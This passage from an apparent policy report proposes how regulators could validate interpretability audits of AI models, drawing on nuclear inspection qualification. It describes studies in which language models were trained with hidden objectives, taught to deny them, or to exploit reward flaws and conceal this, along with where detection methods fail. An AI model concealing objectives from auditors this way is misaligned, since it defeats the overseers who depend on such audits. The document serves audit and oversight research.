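sufficiency = M(only S active) / M(original)

specificity = |change in target behaviour| / sum of |changes| in target and control behaviours

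"Switched off" means the analyst replaces the components' activations with reference values. Suppose the adviser picks Company X in 80% of matched comparisons, 30 points above an even split. Switching off S cuts this excess to 6 points, so necessity is 1 − 6/30 = 0.8. With only S active, the excess is 12 points, so sufficiency is 12/30 = 0.4. If switching off S also moves two unrelated behaviours by 4 points each, specificity is 24/(24 + 4 + 4) = 0.75. Most of the favouritism therefore depends on S, but S alone produces less than half of it. The auditor should compare these scores with those of randomly chosen sets of the same number of components.

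Joshi and colleagues would object to the name of the first score. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, which an average over prompts can't establish, and they warn that other pathways may produce the same behaviour. They still recommend testing in both directions as a practical step. A drafter can avoid the dispute by having the auditor report the intervention and its result, for example "switching off these components cut the excess from 30 points to 6 in these tests". For model B, the auditor must also report whether the router was free to choose other experts.

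The verb in a claim can make it sound stronger than its evidence, and a regulator reading an audit is less likely than a specialist to notice. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to be stronger than the evidence. Typical cases were a probe result reported as what a model "encodes", or a patching result reported as "the circuit". Language models annotated the claims, and the figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 53.5% of claims in the main analysis but 41.9% when the researchers ran it again through an automated pipeline. They stress that the study measures wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

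### Why absence is hardest

An auditor can show that a preference is present with one convincing example, but showing that it is absent requires ruling it out for every company, every trigger and every way the model might represent it. A poor probe score isn't enough because, as Barez and colleagues note, low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

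A shortage of good probes is only part of the problem. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a probe which gives different internal states the same reading can certify that a distinction is present, but not that it is absent. Joshi and colleagues illustrate a similar limit with two iron filings, one magnetised. Someone could look at them, weigh them and pick them up without finding the difference that a magnet would reveal immediately.

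Finding nothing with one tool in one place is therefore weak evidence of absence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report changes to their own computation, got null results after altering one kind of internal object at one depth and asking the model about it immediately. The study lists several ways this design could miss a real effect. The model might be able to report only changes that it has words for, or only changes at depths where the disturbance survives to the output. It might also need to be asked while the change is still in force. An auditor who searches only one layer of model A for favouritism could miss it for similar reasons.

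Some methods are designed to distinguish knowledge a model is hiding from knowledge it never had. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, a technique for detecting whether people recognise something they deny knowing, by comparing the model's activations across different possible answers. The stated condition is that nobody has trained the model to evade the test. A developer that had secretly sold the model's recommendations would have a good reason to train it that way.

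In May 2026, Orgad and colleagues identified verification as a central challenge for regulation. They asked whether interpretability can support credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent, and called the problem "currently largely unsolved", even for models with public weights. So the right to inspect activations would not be enough for auditors to settle a claim of absence. Orgad and colleagues still list verifying absence among the ways interpretability could help regulators.

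No current method supports the claim "this adviser has no hidden preferences", but a drafter can make the problem manageable by limiting what has to be absent. The shopping claim covers only preferences above a certain size, in one release, under listed conditions, and it allows for a known risk of missing one. An auditor can support that claim with a search that has a good record of finding planted preferences in similar models.

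### Proposals for grading evidence

A drafter might prefer to require a minimum grade on an existing scale, and three recent proposals could supply that scale. Barez and colleagues set out five dimensions for evaluating interpretability results. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes a five-tier framework called TRUST. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines on an open platform, and give examples of possible guidelines.

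| Proposal | What it grades | Does the grade depend on one kind of method? |
|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | The components or explanation that a method produces for a behaviour | Largely; three of the five dimensions rely on interventions on components |
| Sanchez and Yu | An interpretation method, across its uses | No, though the top tier favours findings that people can test in new experiments |
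| Lan and colleagues | A study and its claims | The general guidelines mostly don't; the example scorecard applies only to circuits |

The five dimensions in the first proposal are attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Faithfulness compares the importance that a method assigns to each component with the effect of changing it. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the components account for. Stability is whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts. Causal validity covers the three scores above. Human interpretability includes how much better people predict the model's behaviour when they have the explanation.

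These dimensions suit a claim about cause. They are much less useful for the shopping claim, because a method that finds no favouritism produces no components to grade. A reviewer of written reasoning would also score badly on faithfulness and causal validity, even if they did nothing wrong, because the review doesn't identify components. Barez and colleagues warn that pass marks may lack a theoretical basis and that evaluating all five dimensions requires substantial resources.

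TRUST accommodates more kinds of method. Its first tier covers whether the model predicts well, whether the interpretation reflects how the model works, and whether the result is useful to the people who need it. The second requires a credible review by independent experts, and the third requires stable results that different readers understand in the same way. The fourth requires researchers to test the method on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers, and to specify where it applies. The fifth requires a new experiment or intervention that confirms what the method suggested.

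Sanchez and Yu grade four methods as robust, partial or unaddressed on each tier. One of them, SPEX, treats the language model as a black box and hides parts of the input to see which combinations matter. It gets "partial" on three tiers and "unaddressed" on two. The highest grades go to iterative random forests, a method from biology, partly because laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five gene effects it suggested in a heart disease study. But developing that method inspired the framework, and Yu co-wrote papers introducing all four methods, so outsiders should repeat the grading before a regulator relies on it. A good grade also applies to the method, not to a finding about a particular model. CD-T, another of the four, transfers well among transformers, but that would not help an auditor judge a finding about model B.

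The example scorecard from Lan and colleagues comes closest to an ordinary audit form. A language model checks a written explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines, such as evidence of necessity and comparison with a null baseline. The sample explanation satisfies eight and fails two, because it doesn't report repeated runs or alternative ways of trimming the circuit. The tool checks whether the text contains evidence of each test, so someone still has to check the tests. Lan and colleagues insist that their guidelines are not a definitive checklist.

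None of the three proposals produces the error rates that the shopping claim needs. A drafter can still borrow the causal scores for claims about cause, the fourth TRUST tier's requirement for known answers and stated limits, and the practice of specifying the model version. Requiring a minimum grade would be a mistake, especially on the first scale, because it would reintroduce a preference for one kind of method into a standard meant to leave that choice open.

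**Illustrative clause (the author's own wording):**

> Before selecting a method, the auditor shall write down the claim, including the property, the smallest effect that counts, the model version, the conditions of use and the decision that depends on the claim. The auditor shall also record the rates of missed detection and false alarm that the regulator will tolerate, and whether the claim concerns presence, cause or absence. For a claim of presence or absence, the auditor shall not define the property by a method's score or by a component that only some architectures have. If anyone changes the claim after seeing results, the auditor shall report both versions and the reason.

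## Testing a method on the kind of model being audited

Under the shopping claim, a method may miss at most 10% of planted tendencies and raise a false alarm on at most 5% of models without one. Testers have to measure these rates by running the method on models for which they already know the right answer, because the rates can't be inferred from its reputation or its record on other architectures. A method qualifies for a particular claim on a particular kind of model if it performs well enough in this test. Nuclear engineers adopted a similar practice in the 1980s, after detailed instructions failed to make their inspections reliable.

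### How nuclear inspectors came to test their methods

Ultrasonic inspectors look for cracks in a weld by sending pulses of sound into the metal and studying the echoes. In 1970 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued Section XI of its boiler code, which prescribed how to do this in nuclear plants, down to the beam angles and the metal blocks for calibrating the equipment. According to *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (2013), a history of these rules published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the premise was that detailed rules would ensure reliable inspections. The techniques came from manufacturing, and nobody had measured how well they found the damage that develops in a working reactor. Inspectors who followed the rules then missed large cracks, some already leaking.

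An international research programme called PISC measured the problem. In its first trial, teams using procedures based on Section XI inspected thick steel plates with deliberately introduced flaws, and did rather poorly. Fifty teams in 15 countries took part in the second trial, which ended in 1984. They inspected four steel assemblies containing 120 defects, and the organisers then cut the assemblies apart to find out what was in them. Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* reports that ASME-type procedures found more defects when inspectors lowered the cut-off for a reportable echo from 50% to 20% of a reference level. Teams that combined standard and advanced techniques got nearly perfect results, though most needed several weeks to process the data.

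Smooth cracks with sharp edges were the hardest defects to find and mattered most for safety. The calibration blocks contained rounder defects that were easier to detect. A team could therefore calibrate its equipment correctly and still miss the sharp-edged cracks. Crutzen concluded that the blocks were valid for setting up the equipment but not for verifying a procedure's performance.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed an improved procedure through extensive laboratory work and trained teams to use it, but blind tests showed little improvement. ASME then took a different approach in Appendix VIII, published in 1989, which accepts any ultrasonic procedure that passes a test on specimens with known flaws. NRC made the appendix compulsory in a 1999 rule, for which it had proposed "expedited implementation".

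Appendix VIII has separate tests for different materials, including ferritic steel pipes, wrought stainless steel pipes and welds between dissimilar metals. An inspector who qualifies on one doesn't automatically qualify on another. In 2013 there was still no test for cast stainless steel, so plants inspected it under the older prescriptive rules. An interpretability standard should treat model A and model B like different materials, and should also identify architectures that have no test.

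The NRC compared trials on stainless steel piping from 1981, 1985 and 1990 with qualification results up to 2001, and the later inspectors detected more flaws, even counting those who failed the qualification test. This is good evidence that inspectors got better at finding flaws in test specimens, but less direct evidence that they got better at finding cracks in working plants.

### Building the test models

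The test models should be copies of the audited model, or of another model with the same architecture. For model B, that means the same mix of state-space and attention layers, the same number of experts and the same routing. Testers train some copies to favour a company and keep others as controls without that preference. The controls need a similar amount of extra training, on ordinary shopping chats. Otherwise a method could get a perfect score by detecting the extra training rather than the preference.

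Testers can plant a property in several ways. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats in which an assistant showed it, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents per behaviour, which described researchers discovering it in the model. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Half of each group learned by imitating evasive answers, while the rest also learned from confessions marked as bad examples, which made them confess less. Each behaviour therefore exists in four versions, so an auditor can test whether a method's results depend on how the behaviour was trained.

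A qualification test needs this kind of variety, and the drafter should fix the mix in advance so that nobody can fill the test with easy cases. A proposed NRC rule on inspecting reactor nozzles, for example, required 30% to 60% of the test flaws to run along the nozzle's axis. For the shopping adviser, the drafter could set minimum shares for models that favour a company only after a trigger and for models that learned the preference from documents.

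The planted tendency should also be about as strong as the weakest one that the claim covers, which is 10 percentage points. A model that recommends Company X almost every time would be a poor test. After training, testers should check the strength by swapping company names between equivalent products. If the true rate is near 50%, they need about 2,400 comparisons to measure it to within 2 points either way:

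1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,400) ≈ 0.02

They should run the same check on the clean controls, because a copy may have picked up a real preference from its original training data.

Some of the clean advisers used as controls should have harmless habits that might look suspicious, such as a preference for products with long warranties. Appendix VIII had no comparable test of whether inspectors could tell growing cracks from harmless flaws left over from fabrication. NRC believes that inspectors sometimes confused the two, and that plants paid for expensive repairs they didn't need.

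### Running the test blind

One person keeps the list of which models have the planted property. The analysts receive the models labeled with random numbers, without knowing how many are clean, and record a verdict on each before anyone reveals the list. They also record their settings beforehand, including the layers, prompts, software version, random seed and the score that counts as a detection.

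When a threshold decides whether a feature counts as recovered, the verdict can depend on the training seed. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, studied toy models and small sparse dictionaries in settings where they knew the true features. They counted a feature as recovered if some entry in the dictionary pointed in nearly the same direction. At the standard threshold, 55% of the features changed status across three training seeds, even though the average similarity between the features and their best matches moved by at most 0.0054 on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst who could choose a seed after seeing the results could therefore have changed the verdict on a particular feature. The effect may be smaller in real language models, which the study did not test.

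Analysts also need models to practise on, and these should be separate from the test models. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in their final results. In one of their showcase results, sparse autoencoders helped an AI investigator discover a model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Because that model was among the 12, the result would not count towards qualification, though it may well hold up on other models.

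In one international trial, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used open tests for immature techniques and reserved blind tests for established ones. Developers of interpretability methods could likewise use open test models to find and fix weaknesses before attempting a blind test.

The test should cover everything that leads to the verdict, including the analyst. In AuditBench, agents given a tool for making the model continue raw text never used it in two thirds of their runs. In another case, the model had learned to cheat on impossible coding tasks, and the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems. The agent missed this clue and kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Human skill varies too. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, found that ultrasonic examiners who retook a qualification test for one kind of cracking passed only 57% of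 the time on average. In a later trial, NRC found that performance varied widely between teams and took this as support for testing inspectors.

### Positive controls wherever the method takes a reading

A method can do well overall and still fail at some layers or token positions. On OLMo-3, for instance, known moral directions scored below the random baseline at the last token before the reply. The auditor should therefore run a positive control at every layer and token position the conclusion relies on. In model B, this includes the state-space layers and any experts the auditor reads, and the test chats have to activate those experts.

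If the control fails at a position, Reblitz-Richardson treats that position as invalid for the test. A low effective number of dimensions is a useful early warning, but it can't replace the control.

The outcome also needs room to change. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped harmful content into and out of requests to Llama, the model's moral judgement changed consistently, so the intervention worked. But its tendency to refuse changed erratically, because Llama was already refusing between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests and its refusal score had little room to change. For the same reason, an auditor can't use a shopping adviser that already picks Company X every time to test whether an intervention can strengthen that preference.

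Running the control only a few times can also mislead. In GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that argued a harmful request was acceptable, and the model still refused in all seven cases. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with the inserted reasoning changing the model's answer up to about 35% of the time, although it looked like evidence that the decision was irreversible. When Reblitz-Richardson later tried increasingly strong arguments, the strongest changed the model's answer in 6 of 10 cases.

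### How many test models are enough

Suppose a method finds the planted preference in all 29 test copies of model A. If its true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of this would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

and for any lower rate it would be smaller still. This is below 5%, so the result supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. With 28 models, the chance would be 5.2%, just too high.

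On model B, the same method finds 21 of 29, or 72%. It fails, because the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is at least about 56%. If all eight misses involved preferences that appear only after a trigger, excluding triggers from the claim and reporting 21 out of 21 would undermine the test, because the auditor would be choosing the cases after seeing the results. Twenty-one cases would also be too few, since a method with a true rate of 90% would find all 21 about 11% of the time (0.9²¹ ≈ 0.11). The auditor could narrow the claim openly and run a new test, or look for a better method. Combining two methods might help, but the tester would then have to qualify the combination.

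False alarms need more models because the limit is stricter. If the method raises no alarms on 59 clean controls, the calculation is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

so the tester can be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 5%. A handful of clean controls is much less informative. In one international trial, NRC used 22 test blocks, of which 19 had simulated cracks and three were blank. If each blank block counts as one trial, a technique that raised no alarm on any of them could still have a false alarm rate of 63%.

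A test that permits no misses is the cheapest, but it rejects many good methods. Allowing a few misses in a larger test makes it fairer without weakening the 90% requirement:

| Misses allowed | Planted models needed | Chance that a method with a true detection rate of 95% passes | Chance that a method with a true rate of 98% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
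| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. The number of retakes also needs a limit, because a method with a true rate of exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-model test on a single attempt but about a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. An auditor should therefore report every attempt.

These figures assume that the test models are independent of one another. Sixteen runs on one model are not sixteen models, and three copies that learned the same preference from the same documents are not quite three either. If n models come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, a rough correction is

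effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

Thirty models in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 15 independent models.

ASME faced the same choice between cost and certainty when it designed tests for individual inspectors. According to NRC, an inspector who detects only half of all flaws will pass 18% of the time if the test requires finding four out of five. Requiring eight out of ten reduces this to 5%. ASME accepted small tests for inspectors because it combined them with required training and a much larger test of the procedure. In practice, the procedure has to find 30 or more flaws in a blind test without missing any. An interpretability standard could divide the testing similarly, with a large test for each method and a short one for each analyst who uses it.

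### Detection depends on the size of the effect

A single detection rate hides the fact that strong preferences are easier to find than weak ones. The US Department of Defense's handbook on the reliability of inspection methods, MIL-HDBK-1823A (2009), deals with this by estimating the probability of detection as a function of flaw size. For yes-or-no results, a common form of the curve, here with s as the strength of the preference in percentage points, is

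ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·ln(s)

where p is the probability of detection and the tester estimates b₀ and b₁ from models with preferences of different strengths. With invented values of b₀ = −5.1 and b₁ = 3.17, the method finds about 17% of 3-point preferences, 50% of 5-point preferences and 90% of 10-point preferences.

In the handbook's terms, a₉₀ is the size at which the estimated probability reaches 90%. Because a different set of specimens would produce a slightly different curve, engineers usually quote a₉₀/₉₅, a larger size at which they can be 95% confident that the probability is at least 90%. In this example a₉₀ is 10 points, but a₉₀/₉₅ might be 13. The method would then not yet qualify for the shopping claim, though the tester could add more models to narrow the uncertainty.

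The handbook recommends at least 60 flaws for yes-or-no results, twice as many as in the simple test on model A. With the larger number, the regulator learns which preferences the method is likely to miss. The curve also keeps readers from assuming that a detection rate applies to 10-point preferences when the tester planted only 60-point preferences and found them all.

### Stating the validated range

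Toxicologists use the term "applicability domain" for the range of chemicals and conditions for which a test has proved reliable. The OECD, whose test guidelines many chemical regulators accept, gave advice on establishing it in Guidance Document 34 (2005). The document defines validation as showing that a method is reliable and relevant for a defined purpose, so a laboratory can't validate a method in general.

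To show this, laboratories test reference chemicals, whose effects are already known from good earlier data. The set should include different chemical classes and the full range of responses, from harmless to strong, and laboratories should receive the chemicals labeled only by code. Developers of a later test that works on similar principles can use an established set to show that their test performs about as well. Test models with planted properties could serve the same purpose for interpretability, so the developer of a new probe would not have to design a new trial.

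Some limits of a toxicity test follow from how it works. In one common test for skin irritation, laboratories apply a chemical to reconstructed human skin and measure how many cells survive, using a dye that living cells turn purple. Some chemicals change the dye by themselves and can make dead tissue look alive, so laboratories run extra controls for them. A drafter should ask interpretability researchers which limits follow from how their methods work, such as whether a method assumes that the model always uses the same expert subnetworks.

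The ultrasonic rules draw the boundary by requiring each procedure to define the materials, thicknesses and diameters it covers, and to list its essential variables, meaning the equipment and settings that could affect its performance. If a procedure allows a range of values for one of these variables, testers repeat the qualification test at both ends of the range. Moving a variable outside its range requires a new qualification. After a software revision, testers have in practice either run the procedure on a smaller set of flaws or analyzed the changes.

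For the shopping adviser, the validated range on model A might cover conventional transformers with 7 to 70 billion parameters, preferences of at least 10 points (with or without a trigger), English chats of up to 20 turns, and readings at layers 12 to 20. Testers would then need test models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, and both short and long chats. The method would have no validated range on model B, and the auditor should report this even if the method's results there look reasonable.

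### What experiments with planted properties have found

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known blind exercise of this kind. They taught a model about flaws in the scoring system used in its training, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The exercise showed that skilled people can find a hidden objective, but one model and four teams are far too few to estimate a detection rate. The successful teams also had several kinds of evidence, so the result doesn't show how well any one method would have worked alone.

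AuditBench makes larger comparisons possible by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator questions a model, may use one additional tool, and submits ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this process 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

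With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was behavioural, raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as raw text. Methods that read or change the model's internals did less well. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, and steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to misconduct they hadn't learned.

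The investigator's success depended heavily on how the target models had learned their behaviour. Across all the tools, it identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and then imitated evasive answers. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example chats and had also seen confessions marked as bad. The five internal methods raised average success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but reduced it by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two groups with the stronger training against confessing. All these models have the same architecture, so matching the architecture isn't enough to make a test representative.

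Nobody could use these figures directly to qualify a method. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the investigator always submits ten guesses, so there is no false alarm rate. The investigator also doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for, which makes its task harder in that respect than the shopping audit, where the auditor only has to look for favouritism. The comparison of tools used only models built from Llama 3.3 70B, so it provides no evidence about state-space models or mixtures of experts. The researchers also planted the same behaviours in the smaller Qwen 3 14B and released those models too.

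### Whether planted properties are too easy to find

A preference recently planted through narrow training may be much easier to find than one that a model picked up gradually from web pages. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, citing work from 2025 by Minder and colleagues. That work found that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, and that simple techniques can sometimes recover what the training data was about. A method might therefore find all 29 planted preferences in model A by detecting these changes, but miss a natural preference of the same strength.

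Clean controls with similar training address part of this objection. If a method responds only to traces of recent training, it will flag the controls too. But the controls don't help if the planted preference is stored in a more concentrated form than a natural one would be.

Testers can also make the planted properties harder to find by mixing the training examples into a larger and more varied set, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with 3,000 ordinary conversations, or by planting the property earlier in training. In the exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model also exploited flaws that its training had described but never rewarded, which is closer to a natural objective than a memorised habit. A drafter could require the method to pass separately on the hardest group of test models, so that good results on models like AuditBench's easiest group don't hide poor results on models like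 its hardest.

Nuclear researchers had the same worry about artificial cracks, and they compared them with real ones. In PISC II, the echoes from artificial smooth cracks were similar enough to those from real fatigue cracks that Crutzen considered the artificial cracks a good basis for testing. A later programme, described by PNNL, documented the shape and echoes of real stress corrosion cracks to compare them with cracks simulated by several methods. Real cracks remained scarce. In one set of blind tests, according to NRC, most of the weld flaws were cracks that had formed as metal solidified and that researchers had then tightened. A few were stress corrosion cracks grown in a laboratory.

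Interpretability researchers could make a similar comparison whenever a developer discovers an unplanned behaviour in a released model, such as a tendency to flatter users. They could plant the same behaviour in an earlier copy and check whether the method gives similar readings on both models. This would make good use of past failures, but it would have its own bias, because it would include only natural behaviours that somebody had found.

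Good specimens don't guarantee good inspections in the field. At the North Anna nuclear plant, inspectors missed stress corrosion cracking in a weld between dissimilar metals, and workers found five cracks while preparing it for repair. The NRC lists problems with the probe's design, the use of manual inspection, the technical justification and the site-specific mock-up.

The objection limits what a pass can show, but the test is still useful. If planted preferences are easier to find, a method that misses 8 of 29 in model B will probably do worse on natural ones, and the regulator has good reason not to rely on it. A pass on model A is weaker evidence than a failure. The auditor should report that the method finds at least 90% of *planted* preferences, and the regulator should expect the rate for natural ones to be lower by an unknown amount.

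### Cost

The basic test requires 88 models for each architecture, 29 with the property and 59 without. The tester can avoid the expense of training 88 large models from scratch by training adapters, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Adapters are small sets of additional weights that modify a model while its original weights stay fixed, so many test models can share one base model. Training each behaviour took 6,000 conversations or 40,000 documents, all written by other AI models. Adapters may leave more obvious traces than full training, so the tester should include some fully trained models if the budget allows.

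Running the method can take more compute than building the models. The AuditBench comparison involved 56 × 13 × 16 = 11,648 investigations, each with a budget of 25,000 tokens for the investigator alone, or about 290 million tokens in total. A qualification test of one method on 88 models would be far smaller. If the plan allows no misses, the tester can also stop at the first miss, which saves compute when the method is poor.

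A set of test models can be reused as long as it stays secret, which makes sharing attractive. US nuclear utilities jointly funded the programme that implements Appendix VIII, and EPRI runs the tests. AI developers whose models have similar architectures could similarly share a set, but a developer with an unusual design would have to pay for its own. That expense would burden small companies and anyone trying a new architecture.

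The drafter can reduce the burden by requiring less testing when the stakes are lower. Ten detections in ten trials support a detection rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence, which may be enough for a model that gives advice about kettles but not for one that gives advice about medicines. A developer that lacks the resources for any test can still submit its findings, but the auditor should treat them only as leads to investigate and should not accept a null result as evidence of absence.

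**Illustrative clause (the author's own wording):**

> An auditor may rely on a method to claim that a property is present or absent only within the method's validated range. To establish this range, an independent tester shall run the method, with settings fixed in advance, on models that share the audited model's architecture. Some of these models shall have the property planted in them at the smallest size the claim covers, and others shall be clean controls with comparable training. The analysts shall not know which are which. The results shall show, with 95% confidence, that the method meets the detection and false alarm rates in the claim. The auditor shall run a positive control wherever the method is used to take a reading, and shall draw no conclusion from a null result where the control fails. The auditor shall report every attempt to validate the method.

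## Checking that analysts and methods agree

In a real audit, unlike a qualification test, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and the regulator usually sees one analyst's conclusion from one method. Another analyst might have reached a different conclusion by using the same method with different settings, or by using a different method. A standard needs a rule for each kind of disagreement.

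### Two analysts with one method

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far a conclusion depends on the analyst's settings. The study applied circuit discovery to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, on the standard task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". An analyst looking for the circuit behind this behaviour must make seven choices. Mahale took every option from a published implementation, so that a competent analyst could defend any of them, and registered the plan before running the experiment.

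The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings. One way of ranking connections crashed every time, and Mahale did not fix it because the software library was part of what the study tested. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and in the rest no circuit met the threshold.

A short program then turned each circuit into a claim of the kind a provider might put in its EU documentation. The claim stated whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, which allows nine different claims. To find how often two analysts would disagree, Mahale calculated

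F = 1 − Σ n꜀(n꜀ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the 7,561 analyses and n꜀ is the number that gave claim c. F is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different claims, and it came to 73.2%. Nine equally common claims would have given about 89%.

The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers. These claims contradict each other, and someone monitoring the model would look in a different place depending on which one the provider filed.

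Mahale proposes a filing criterion for such evidence. If π is the share of analyses that give the most common claim, and α is the tolerance a regulator has chosen, a provider may file the claim only if

π ≥ 1 − α

The loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 20%, would require at least 80% of the analyses to agree. Measured agreement was 41.1%, about half of that. Agreement reached only 72.9% for a much vaguer claim, which was written for a person affected by a decision and had only two possible versions.

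Standardising the most influential setting may not solve the problem. The last column below shows how often two analysts would still disagree if they shared one choice and made the others freely.

| Choice | Options that ran | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for scoring a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces the connections outside the circuit | 7 | 70.1% |
| Quantity used to rank connections | 6 | 70.2% |
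| Threshold for selecting the circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| How the analyst alters the prompts for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Standardising the metric reduces disagreement between claims the most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagree. The metric accounts for only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, while the replacement for missing connections and the altered prompts jointly account for 78.8%. Someone who compared only the circuits would therefore standardise the replacement and the prompts, and would leave most of the disagreement between claims unresolved.

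The small effect of the seed suggests that an easier check, redrawing the input data and comparing the resulting circuits, can miss large disagreements. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend redrawing the data at least 100 times. As a preliminary guideline, they suggest calling a circuit stable if pairs of the resulting circuits share on average more than 80% of the connections found in either one. They also recommend that analysts justify their settings and vary the intervention, which Mahale's results suggest matters more. In those results, when every setting could vary, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and only 1% of pairs shared more than 80%.

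#### How much circuit size explains

Circuits in the study ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and size accounts for much of the disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, 27.5% of pairs led to different claims, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections, so circuit discovery does better than chance. When the claims also left out size and named only a group of layers, 27.1% of pairs still led to different claims.

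All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, but so did random sets of that size, because sets that large involve nearly every component in the model. A provider could therefore meet the filing criterion with a circuit too large for its description to be informative. A standard that adopts the criterion should also require the provider to report the result for random circuits of the same size.

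#### Whether the circuits are really different

Two circuits can look different and do the same job, so the analysts in Mahale's study may have been describing one mechanism in different ways. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. When they changed the input text but kept the task the same, they got structurally different circuits that performed the same computation. They give three possible reasons: the search may be unstable, several minimal circuits may work equally well, or the model may contain several independent pathways for the task.

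Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, which sounds moderately good. But two circuits that are each right most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015. Knowing which examples one circuit got right said almost nothing about which ones the other would get right, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

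This is a good reply to the objection as it applies to filing, but it doesn't show that the model contains many different mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and accuracy at the least accurate size was about 51%, close to guessing between two names. Two circuits that are nearly guessing will have a kappa near zero whatever the model does. Where accuracy reached 95%, kappa depends on a small number of errors. The safest reading is that many defensible settings produce circuits that explain little, and that the analyst may not notice.

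Scoring a circuit by whole source components can make it look more accurate than it is. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared these scores with scores for individual connections and found that they overstated circuit accuracy by between 0.22 and 0.85. An auditor should therefore ask for scores for individual connections.

#### Limits of the study and of the criterion

The study covers one task on one small model from 2019. Larger models have more components, which could make disagreement either more or less common. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160m, with success criteria fixed in advance, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The surviving circuits were also an uneven sample, with 52% coming from one of the four metrics. A drafter should not quote 73.2% as the disagreement rate for interpretability in general, or even for circuit discovery on a current model.

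The criterion is more useful than the number because a regulator can apply it without deciding which settings are correct. The provider lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, publishes the code that turns results into claims, and reports how often the claims agree. The provider could cheat by leaving out settings that would produce disagreement, or by wording the claim so loosely that every result counts as agreement. An independent tester should therefore approve the list and the code before anyone sees results.

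The criterion also suits explanations better than claims of absence. Suppose an analyst searches for favouritism in the shopping adviser on model A, using 20 defensible combinations of settings, and finds none with 18 of them. The conclusion that there is no favouritism would pass with a tolerance of 10%, because 90% of the combinations support it. But if the other two combinations were the only ones with chats in which the shopper was in a hurry, the analyst may have found a real trigger, and should investigate those two results before reporting anything.

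### Two explanations of one small network

Analysts who choose different kinds of evidence can disagree more deeply than analysts who choose different settings. The contradictory studies that Lan and colleagues describe examined small networks trained on group operations, which combine two elements of a finite set, such as two ways of shuffling five cards. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues concluded instead that the networks rely on neurons that sort the elements into equal-sized subsets called cosets.

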